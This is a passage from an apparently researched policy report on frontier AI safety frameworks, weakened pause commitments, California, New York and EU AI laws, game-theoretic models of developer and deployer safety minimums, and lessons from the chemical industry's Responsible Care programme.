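OpenAI's change came earlier and was less complete. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk score, with safeguards in place, was no higher than "medium", and it had to stop developing any model that still scored "critical". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the four-level scale and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development as well. The old score also took safeguards into account, so the new rule isn't necessarily weaker, but it replaces a fixed level with a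 judgement by OpenAI's leaders after advice from an internal safety group.

The same update added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of the decision to stop treating persuasion as a risk under the framework.

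Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for putting a model on hold if it reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The February 2025 version added that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In its framework from the same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it could not reduce the model's critical risks. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta and the other three among companies that have "weakened or voided" such pledges, and its reviewers thought the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

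### The argument against pausing alone

An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a passage quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy's reasoning is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

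Anthropic also changed its policy because unclear test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and the federal government had lost interest in safety rules. Some of the protections that the old policy implied might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND says its highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible." A company that can't keep a promise has to break it or change it, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with changing its promise openly. He also thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments convincing.

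The argument about rivals is sound but incomplete. If three developers are level and one stops for six months, the world probably gets equally dangerous models at about the same time. But each company has an interest in thinking its rivals careless, and each can make the same argument about the others. If they all do, nobody pauses, even if all of them would like to. The argument also leaves out that a pause might persuade governments to act. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would do this, and a leading company that gave up six months of revenue would be harder to ignore than one that published another report.

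According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea of a pause if the leading companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together and could check on each other, but none had offered to pause first.

However, OpenAI did slow down on its own that summer. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its next model, Astra, and was pausing some of the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, also cites a recent security incident involving the hosting site Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's stronger monitoring added about 20% to its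 computing needs.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) later supported the rating, reporting that Astra, with its safeguards off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

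This is good evidence that a framework can influence a company when it matters. OpenAI accepted a delay and a large cost while its competitors were free to continue, which companies cannot afford to do according to the argument against lone pauses. But the slowdown was partial and short, and OpenAI chose its length. The company was also rewriting the framework the month a model first came near the top threshold. It may have done so because it had learned what a Critical model needs or because it found the old rules inconvenient, and under a voluntary framework it can act on either reason.

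### What the three laws require

Developers of the largest models must write a safety framework, or something close to it, under California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025), New York's RAISE Act (signed that December) and the EU's AI Act. The AI Act's duties are broadly worded, so a code of practice gives the details. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and code |
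|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Models with the full duties | Trained with over 10²⁶ operations, by a company with at least $500 million in revenue | Same | Trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or named by the AI Office |
| Publication | Framework, with redactions | Framework, with redactions | Summary of the framework |
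| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No protection in the final text | Protected under a separate EU directive |
| Outside evaluation | Company says whether it used any | Company says whether it used any | Required by the code, with exceptions |
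| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

CSIS gives January 2027 as the starting date for SB 53 as well, which appears to be a mistake.

The "operations" in the table are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. Using public estimates, CSIS counted only three models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4) above the American limit in May 2026. About fifteen more were above the European limit. The American count is probably too low, since companies often keep their training figures secret. Anthropic has published a compliance document for SB 53 even though none of its models is among the three.

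The two American laws cover catastrophes, generally defined as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of control over AI. The death of one teenager is far below that threshold, and Grok's sexualised images are a different kind of harm. EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and they can treat a single death as a serious incident that the developer must report within ten days.

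The penalties differ even more. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million. Under SB 53, the same developer would pay at most $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of its turnover, which is probably less than it would lose by delaying a major model by a day.

Lawmakers argued hardest about outside checks. Both American bills at some point required developers to undergo them, and CSIS reports that New York removed the requirement after fierce opposition. The European code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a suitable expert. Industry complained that even this went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

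### Safety outcomes and self-written rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and follow it. It does not set a maximum level of risk for a model or require anyone to delay a release. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy would therefore have been lawful even if SB 53 had covered every word of the old version.

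The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, prohibiting a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators removed this duty about outcomes when they brought the law into line with California's. SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of its American successors includes that duty.

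The AI Act comes closer to requiring an outcome, because developers of the largest models must reduce the risks they find. Under the code, they must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they go ahead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both SB 53 and the code, rules out deploying a model whose risk is above acceptable levels until further safeguards reduce it. OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable and whether a model exceeds it. But the Commission can disagree, order the company to reduce the risk, and ultimately restrict or withdraw the model. California's attorney general has no comparable power under SB 53.

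OpenAI's document also shows that a law can add to voluntary practice. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025. Thirteen months later, it published the compliance framework (OpenAI, 2026), which includes "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories, as the EU code requires. The new section is thin. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and relies mainly on monitoring after release, whereas it defines three tiers of capability for weapons and hacking. Still, OpenAI must now account to a regulator for a risk it was previously free to drop.

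OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two documents, one for complying with the law and one for their own more ambitious policy. OpenAI's compliance framework meets "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also covers SB 53 separately from its own policy. The separation is sensible because the laws define catastrophe differently than the companies do. But the promises most worth enforcing may be in the companies' own policies, which are harder to enforce.

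### Who signed the code, and the first alleged breach

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the EU code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A company that does not sign still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

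Mistral signed the code, which requires developers of the largest models to give their frameworks to the AI Office but does not always require them to publish the full text. Mistral may therefore have a framework that the Future of Life Institute's graders never saw, though an unpublished framework would not fulfil its promise in Seoul to publish one.

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated High for hacking, without a safeguard that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the safeguard was only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute was thus over what a sentence in OpenAI's framework meant, and a vaguer sentence would have been harder to challenge. Only the attorney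 general can take such a case to court.

In the EU, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. The second channel could be useful because these companies may notice that a model behaves differently from its documentation long before a regulator does.

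### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Congress could still override all the American state rules by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light federal law that would replace the state ones.

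The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal move of this kind since that order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its legal position is largely right, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a federal agency can override one only with power Congress has given it. But a lawsuit or a threat to funding may discourage a state from passing another AI law.

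The most serious attempt at a bargain was a draft bill of June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and put some existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and Roll Call quoted a safety group that thought it did too little about advanced AI.

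On frontier safety alone, that exchange would not obviously be a loss. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an audit, so a federal law requiring two a year could be stricter than both. But Congress might weaken the audits and keep the suspension.

The administration has meanwhile intervened in the release of frontier models. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software flaws by itself, the White House considered requiring companies to submit their most capable models for review before release. According to CSIS, the order it issued in June 2026 made this review voluntary. That same month, however, the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. No state law on frontier models gives officials such a drastic power, and the companies had no published threshold for predicting when it would be used.

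Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The patchwork of state laws was still in place in early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects it to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible.

### Binding the laggards or fixing a low standard

CSIS found that American states passed bills that resembled what companies already did and rejected stricter ones. Supporters see an advantage in this, arguing that nobody can credibly call a practice unworkable when Anthropic and OpenAI have followed it for years, and that a law extends it to companies that would not adopt it voluntarily. California, for example, requires xAI to publish a framework and follow it. Companies can no longer quietly ignore their own rules, and SB 53 gives legal protection to employees who report serious dangers.

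The case is weaker for the companies furthest behind. The American laws impose their full duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a developer with a very capable model and few paying customers can fall outside them. Newsom raised a similar problem when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller models might become "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered.

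A law of this kind can also favour vague promises over careful ones. Imagine two developers in California, both above the revenue limit. One promises to test every model for biological risk with outside experts, wait for their report, and withhold the model if two of them object. The other promises to assess biological risk "using appropriate methods". If both release a model after a hurried week of internal tests, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must address, so the second company has to write something, but its lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible. The first company may well do the same when it next revises its framework.

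Critics who say these laws set a low standard are therefore right about the current American texts, but the standard may rise. CSIS reports that Illinois has since approved SB 315, a bill structured much like SB 53 but with compulsory outside evaluation. Legislators there were able to add one duty to an approach that other states had already tried. A three-year federal freeze would stop that process unless the federal law imposed stronger duties of its own.

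None of the American laws removes the reason companies gave for dropping their promises to pause. Anthropic argues that it cannot hold back alone while careless rivals continue, and it would like outside bodies to decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require these rivals to publish their plans but let them continue. Only the EU has a regulator that could make a careless developer stop, a power it has had since August.

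## Economic models of a legal minimum and whom it should bind

Anthropic's fear that careless rivals would carry on if it paused alone reflects a standard problem in economics. Suppose two developers sell similar models, and each decides whether to pay for safeguards. If both do, each earns 4. If neither does, each earns 3, perhaps because scandals put some customers off AI altogether. If only one does, it earns 2, while its rival saves money, releases sooner and earns 5.

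| | B uses safeguards | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A uses safeguards | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 2, B earns 5 |
| A drops them | A earns 5, B earns 2 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If developer B uses safeguards, developer A earns 4 by using them too and 5 by dropping them. If B drops them, A earns 2 with safeguards and 3 without. A gains 1 by dropping them in either case, and so does B. Both therefore drop them and earn 3, although each would earn 4 if both used them. Promising to use safeguards doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

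A legal minimum reverses this if the expected penalty, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, is above 1. A fine of 6 with a one-in-four chance of paying costs 1.5 on average. A developer without safeguards then earns 3.5 against a careful rival and 1.5 against a careless one, so it would earn more with safeguards in both cases. Both developers use them, neither pays a fine, and each earns 4. With only a one-in-ten chance of paying, the same fine costs 0.6 on average, which is too little to change either developer's choice.

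Real penalties differ widely on this test. If each point were worth $10 million, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, would equal 0.1 points, which is too little even if the developer were certain to pay it. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would equal 60 points, so a 2% chance of paying it would be enough.

### When customers or disasters reward caution

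The example assumes that customers do not reward safety. Suppose instead that some customers leave a careless developer for a careful one, which moves profit of *x* from the first to the second. When only one developer uses safeguards, it now earns 2 + *x* and its rival earns 5 − *x*. If *x* is above 1, each developer earns more with safeguards whatever its rival does, so the developers need no law to make them careful.

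Some evidence suggests that *x* is small. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American users. Among those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher, yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of all users, against 58% for ChatGPT. Trust also came largely from experience. Of the people who used Claude, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it. A company may therefore struggle to win customers with a quality they can't see until they have switched. But the survey asked about trust and privacy, which are only loosely related to safety, and people choose an assistant for many other reasons.

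Customers may pay more for protection they can be sure of. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, and the average bid was close to what economic theory recommends. Few real labels can guarantee anything, but a law that made safety claims easier to check might still raise *x* and so rely less on fines. Such a law would do little for people who aren't customers, such as the women whose photographs other people altered with Grok.

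A developer may also be careful because a disaster would ruin it along with its rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If either gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, even if no law requires it to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their internal models can do, which is a reason to require disclosure even if the law sets no minimum level of safety.

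However, the risk may have to be very high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates results for two developers that are each either always careful or never careful. Mutual caution is stable only if carelessness carries at least a 51.5% risk of losing everything, and mutual carelessness remains stable up to a risk of 92.1%. Those thresholds depend on the game's payoffs. But in both models a company considers only its own losses, and the harms to teenagers and to people in fake nudes did not threaten to put the whole industry out of business.

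### A developer and a deployer

A legal minimum also has to bind the right company, because one company often builds its product on another's model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that brings a model to a safety level β₀ and a deployer that then raises it to β₁. They share the revenue, and each pays for its own safety work. In the simplest version, where safety is the only attribute, their payoffs are:

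Developer: U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Deployer: U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. Cost rises with the square of the improvement, so twice the improvement costs four times as much. Customers reward safety in this model, since revenue rises with β₁, so any failure has a different cause from the one in the rivals' game.

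The deployer moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. Each additional unit of safety brings it (1 − δ)r in revenue at a marginal cost of 2c₁(β₁ − β₀). It adds safety until the two are equal, for a total addition of (1 − δ)r/2c₁. That amount does not depend on how much safety the developer has added, so each unit from the developer raises final safety by one unit. By the same reasoning, the developer stops at β₀ = δr/2c₀.

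A legal minimum on the developer sets a lower limit for β₀, and one on the deployer sets a lower limit for β₁. Either company can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing. The illustrative figures below assume a fixed, equal split of revenue, *r* = 2, and both cost parameters equal to 1.

| Legal minimum | Developer's safety work | Added by deployer | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff | Joint payoff |
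|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 on deployer | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 on developer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.59 |
| 0.6 on developer, 1.2 on deployer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.68 |

A minimum of 0.8 on the deployer alone makes the product less safe than it would be with no law, an effect Laufer and colleagues call backfiring. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.8 regardless, so it does no safety work, collects half the revenue and earns 0.80 instead of 0.75. The deployer does all the work at a cost of 0.64 and keeps 0.16, still more than it would get by withdrawing.

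In this example, any minimum on the deployer between 0.75 and 1.0 backfires. Below 0.75, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. Above 1.0, the law does make the product safer, but the developer does only enough work to stop the deployer from withdrawing, and the deployer makes no profit.

A minimum of 0.6 on the developer works better. The deployer still adds 0.5, so safety rises to 1.1 and the joint payoff rises from 1.50 to 1.59. The developer loses 0.01, however, and might lobby against a law that benefits the two companies together.

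Both companies gain if the law binds both. Each normally stops too early because it pays the whole cost of its own improvement but receives only half of the extra revenue. They could agree to do more, but once the developer had done its part, the deployer would earn more by going back to adding 0.5. The law makes the agreement enforceable. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some small increase in both companies' obligations leaves both better off. They suggest this may explain why some companies call for regulation, though a company may also want a law because it will hurt a competitor.

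### Bargaining and performance

In the full model, the companies negotiate the split after the government announces the law and before either invests. In the paper's example with *r* = 1, safety is 0.50 without a law. If the law sets a minimum of 0.49 for the deployer, and the companies choose the split with the highest joint payoff, safety falls to 0.49. The drop is tiny, but the developer's share of revenue rises from 50% to almost 88%, and the deployer only breaks even. In simulations, the law also backfired under three other standard bargaining rules. For a fixed split, backfiring was more severe and occurred over a wider range of minimums when the developer took a larger share.

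Laufer and colleagues then add performance as a second attribute that brings in revenue. The cost of improving performance can interact with the cost of improving safety. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests might also make it less helpful, while cleaner data might improve both safety and performance.

They solved nearly 50,000 versions of this game in a basic case without that interaction, and again found both laws that backfired and laws that benefited everyone. They then varied the interaction. When the law bound only the deployer, the developer worked only on performance and left safety to the deployer. When the law bound both companies, and safety and performance work made each other cheaper, both exceeded their minimums. As the two kinds of work came into conflict, the companies had less reason to invest in performance. A legal minimum can therefore make the product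 less useful to users. How much less depends on the technical relationship between safety and performance, which they assumed and did not measure.

### Products built on other companies' models

AI agents can partly test this picture, because many run on another company's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents.

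The gaps affected 66% of entries for workplace agents and 44% for chat-based ones. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in every safety category. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as HubSpot's Breeze, generally offered safeguards as optional extras and left customers to set them up. HubSpot can't foresee everything customers will use Breeze for, and they have no way to inspect the underlying model.

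The index shows that a deployer may know little about the safety of what it buys, and that the deployer's customers may know even less. It does not show that the undisclosed safety work never took place. The researchers read documents and did not test the agents, and only four companies gave substantive comments when asked to correct their entries. The pattern also does not confirm backfiring, in which developers do less because the law binds deployers. The large developers disclosed the most.

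Developers could close some of these gaps through their contracts. In *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, reviewed the rules that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta set for deployers. It found that all six offered safety tools, but only Microsoft reviewed and approved requests to weaken its monitoring for abuse. When users of Snapchat's My AI reported a bad answer, the report went to Snapchat and not to OpenAI, whose model My AI used. A deployer that was breaking the developer's rules had no incentive to pass such reports on. The companies may have changed their rules since the review.

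The review also reveals a weakness in Laufer and colleagues' model, which assumes that the deployer can only add to the developer's safety work. A real deployer may be able to switch off the developer's filter. A legal minimum for the developer would then protect users only if the law also stopped the deployer from undoing that work.

Legal writers reach a similar conclusion about dividing responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that placing every duty on one company makes it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a developer can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once a deployer connects the model to particular tools. The EU's AI Act partly deals with this problem. For example, a company that turns a general chatbot into software for selecting job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk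 system, and the original provider must cooperate with it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive also extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to makers of defective software and components.

California divides the duties between SB 53, which covers developers, and Adam's Law, which covers whoever offers a chatbot to users. By itself, Adam's Law resembles the deployer-only rule that backfires in the economic model. The risk of that is small for OpenAI, Google and Meta, which build their own models and have nobody to pass the safety work to. It is greater for a small companion app built on another company's model, because the model's developer could leave protecting children to the app.

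### How well the assumptions hold

In the model, both companies and the regulator know exactly how safe the product is. Real safety is not a single number, so if the law measures only a chatbot's answers to single questions, a company can meet the minimum and neglect safety in long conversations. SB 53 sets no level of safety, so it has no real equivalent of the 0.6 in the example. The EU's deepfake ban comes closer, but it doesn't set a number either.

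Uncertain enforcement can make backfiring worse. Suppose the law requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.8, and the developer does no safety work because it expects the deployer to comply. The deployer earns 0.16 if it complies, but 0.25 if it ignores the law and adds only its usual 0.5. If it expects a penalty worth less than 0.09, it will break the law, and the product will be half as safe as it would have been without the law. A developer that expected this would resume its own safety work, so the danger is greatest when developers wrongly expect deployers to comply.

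The result also depends on how the companies agree on a price. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one developer that supplies several competing deployers and found that a minimum on either side never reduced safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not directly modelling competition and bargaining. The timing of the deal seems especially important. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards. Its safety work saves deployers money they would otherwise spend on meeting the minimum, so it can charge them more. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies settle the split before the developer invests, and the developer gains nothing by making compliance cheaper.

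Many deployers pay a price that the developer can change later, which is closer to Tsoy's version. Backfiring is therefore probably less common than the original theorem implies, though a long contract on fixed terms could still cause it. Tsoy also finds that without a law, developers may do too little safety work because they recover only part of its value to deployers. That supports a legal minimum for developers even if backfiring never happens. But like the original, Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result is weak evidence about laws on frontier models.

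Both main economic models also have only one developer. With several, a developer that did no safety work might lose deployers to a more careful rival. Switching is possible, since nine of the 30 agents in the index explicitly let customers choose between models from different developers. But the threat of switching would discipline a developer only if deployers could tell which model was safer, and Staufer and colleagues found little published information on how safe agents are once deployers have built them. Competition can also make things worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that when an industry splits into more companies, more of a fixed pool of resources goes into speed.

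### Compliance costs and small companies

Opponents of a legal minimum argue that it would protect the largest companies from competition. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a company has to hire a lawyer, write a risk assessment and pay an auditor whether it has a thousand users or a billion. A $2 million audit would cost 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 10% for one earning $20 million. Fudenberg and Koh cite recent warnings that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Laufer and colleagues, whose model otherwise supports well-placed regulation, accept that putting every duty on deployers might burden the "little guy" and slow the adoption of AI.

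The worked example shows why a fixed compliance cost is a particular risk for the deployer. With a minimum of 0.8 on the deployer alone, the deployer earns only 0.16, so a fixed compliance cost of 0.2 would cause a loss unless the developer did a little more of the safety work. With the minimum of 0.6 on the developer, the deployer earns 0.85 and could easily pay the same cost.

None of these economic models measures what compliance costs real companies of different sizes. Civitai's spending on moderation gives some idea of the burden, but Civitai hosts other people's image models and so has an unusual amount to moderate. A company in that position has good reason to fear another fixed expense.

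American lawmakers have mostly responded with the revenue thresholds in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Adam's Law. These thresholds address the objection about cost but leave the customers of small companies less protected. An exemption based on revenue is easier to defend for an expensive audit than for a basic safeguard, such as a working way to report abuse.

It would be better for the developer to do the work that needs doing only once. If 1,000 deployers each spent $50,000 testing the same model for the same fault, they would spend $50 million in total. The developer could run the test for far less and share the results with all of them. Deployers would still have to do the work that depends on their own products. Free tools can reduce those costs further, as OpenAI's classifier for CSAM may do.

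Placing more duties on developers also risks reducing competition. Tsoy finds that an overly strict minimum could drive a developer out of the market, and nearly all the agents in the index already depend on models from three companies. If only those three could afford to comply, deployers would have even less choice, and a fault in one model would affect a larger share of the products people use.

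## Self-regulation and legal duties in other industries

Laws on AI safety are too new to show whether the economic models are right. Chemical manufacturers, social media platforms and software companies have operated under voluntary schemes and legal duties for longer, although none of these industries is a close match for AI.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and at the end of the decade the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could meet that requirement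 by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and when researchers first tested the programme's results, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that US plants have had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987, whether or not their owners belong to the association. Their data ran to 1996 and covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's total with the total expected that year for a plant of its size and line of business.

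Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, but that method depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully.

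Over the same decade, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. A report on members alone would probably have shown a large decline and credited it to the programme. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) still presents figures this way, listing a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 with no comparison group. AI companies' counts of blocked prompts have the same weakness, and outsiders can't correct for it because no law makes every AI developer report harm in a common unit, as chemical plants report pounds of arsenic. The catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent are also so rare that even a complete record of them would be little help in judging how safe any one company is.

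### Why poor performers may join

Economists call it "adverse selection" when a scheme attracts the wrong members. If nobody checks whether companies follow the codes, a dirty company can join without following them. After an accident, it can cite its membership to a court or a journalist as evidence that it followed accepted practice. A clean company has less to fear, so it gains less from this protection. Once both belong, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", and the dirty company faces less pressure to improve.

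AI companies fit this pattern only partly. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index despite having joined two voluntary schemes, while xAI and DeepSeek, which also failed, never joined Thorn's scheme. A stricter voluntary scheme might have exposed Mistral, but only a law could have bound the companies that did not join.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a scheme run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body. The researcher Joseph Rees judged the nuclear scheme highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and the institute could take its concerns to the government regulator. The institute shared its assessments with the regulator twice, and one case ended in a shutdown order. Frontier AI also has few companies, so they could watch each other fairly easily. But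 they compete fiercely, and the American laws on frontier models do not let any regulator shut down a careless developer.

### Fewer accidents, and outside certification

Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, before the programme required outside certification. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents.

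Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, suggest that companies follow safety rules out of self-interest. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Similarly, an AI developer loses its own property if someone steals its model, but may lose very little when a customer makes a fake nude of a stranger. Voluntary measures are therefore more likely to prevent model theft than fake nudes.

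Critics of Responsible Care wanted outsiders to check it. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced peer review in 1996, but the reviewers did not check emissions or compliance with the law. From 2005 it required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, claims that King and Lenox's research directly helped to improve the programme.

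*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), found that members' emissions fell relative to those of other plants after certification became compulsory. The published version (2019), which covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. But Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies of ISO 14001, a general environmental management standard that also uses outside auditors, in which certified plants cut their pollution more than others did. They consider these studies the most systematic.

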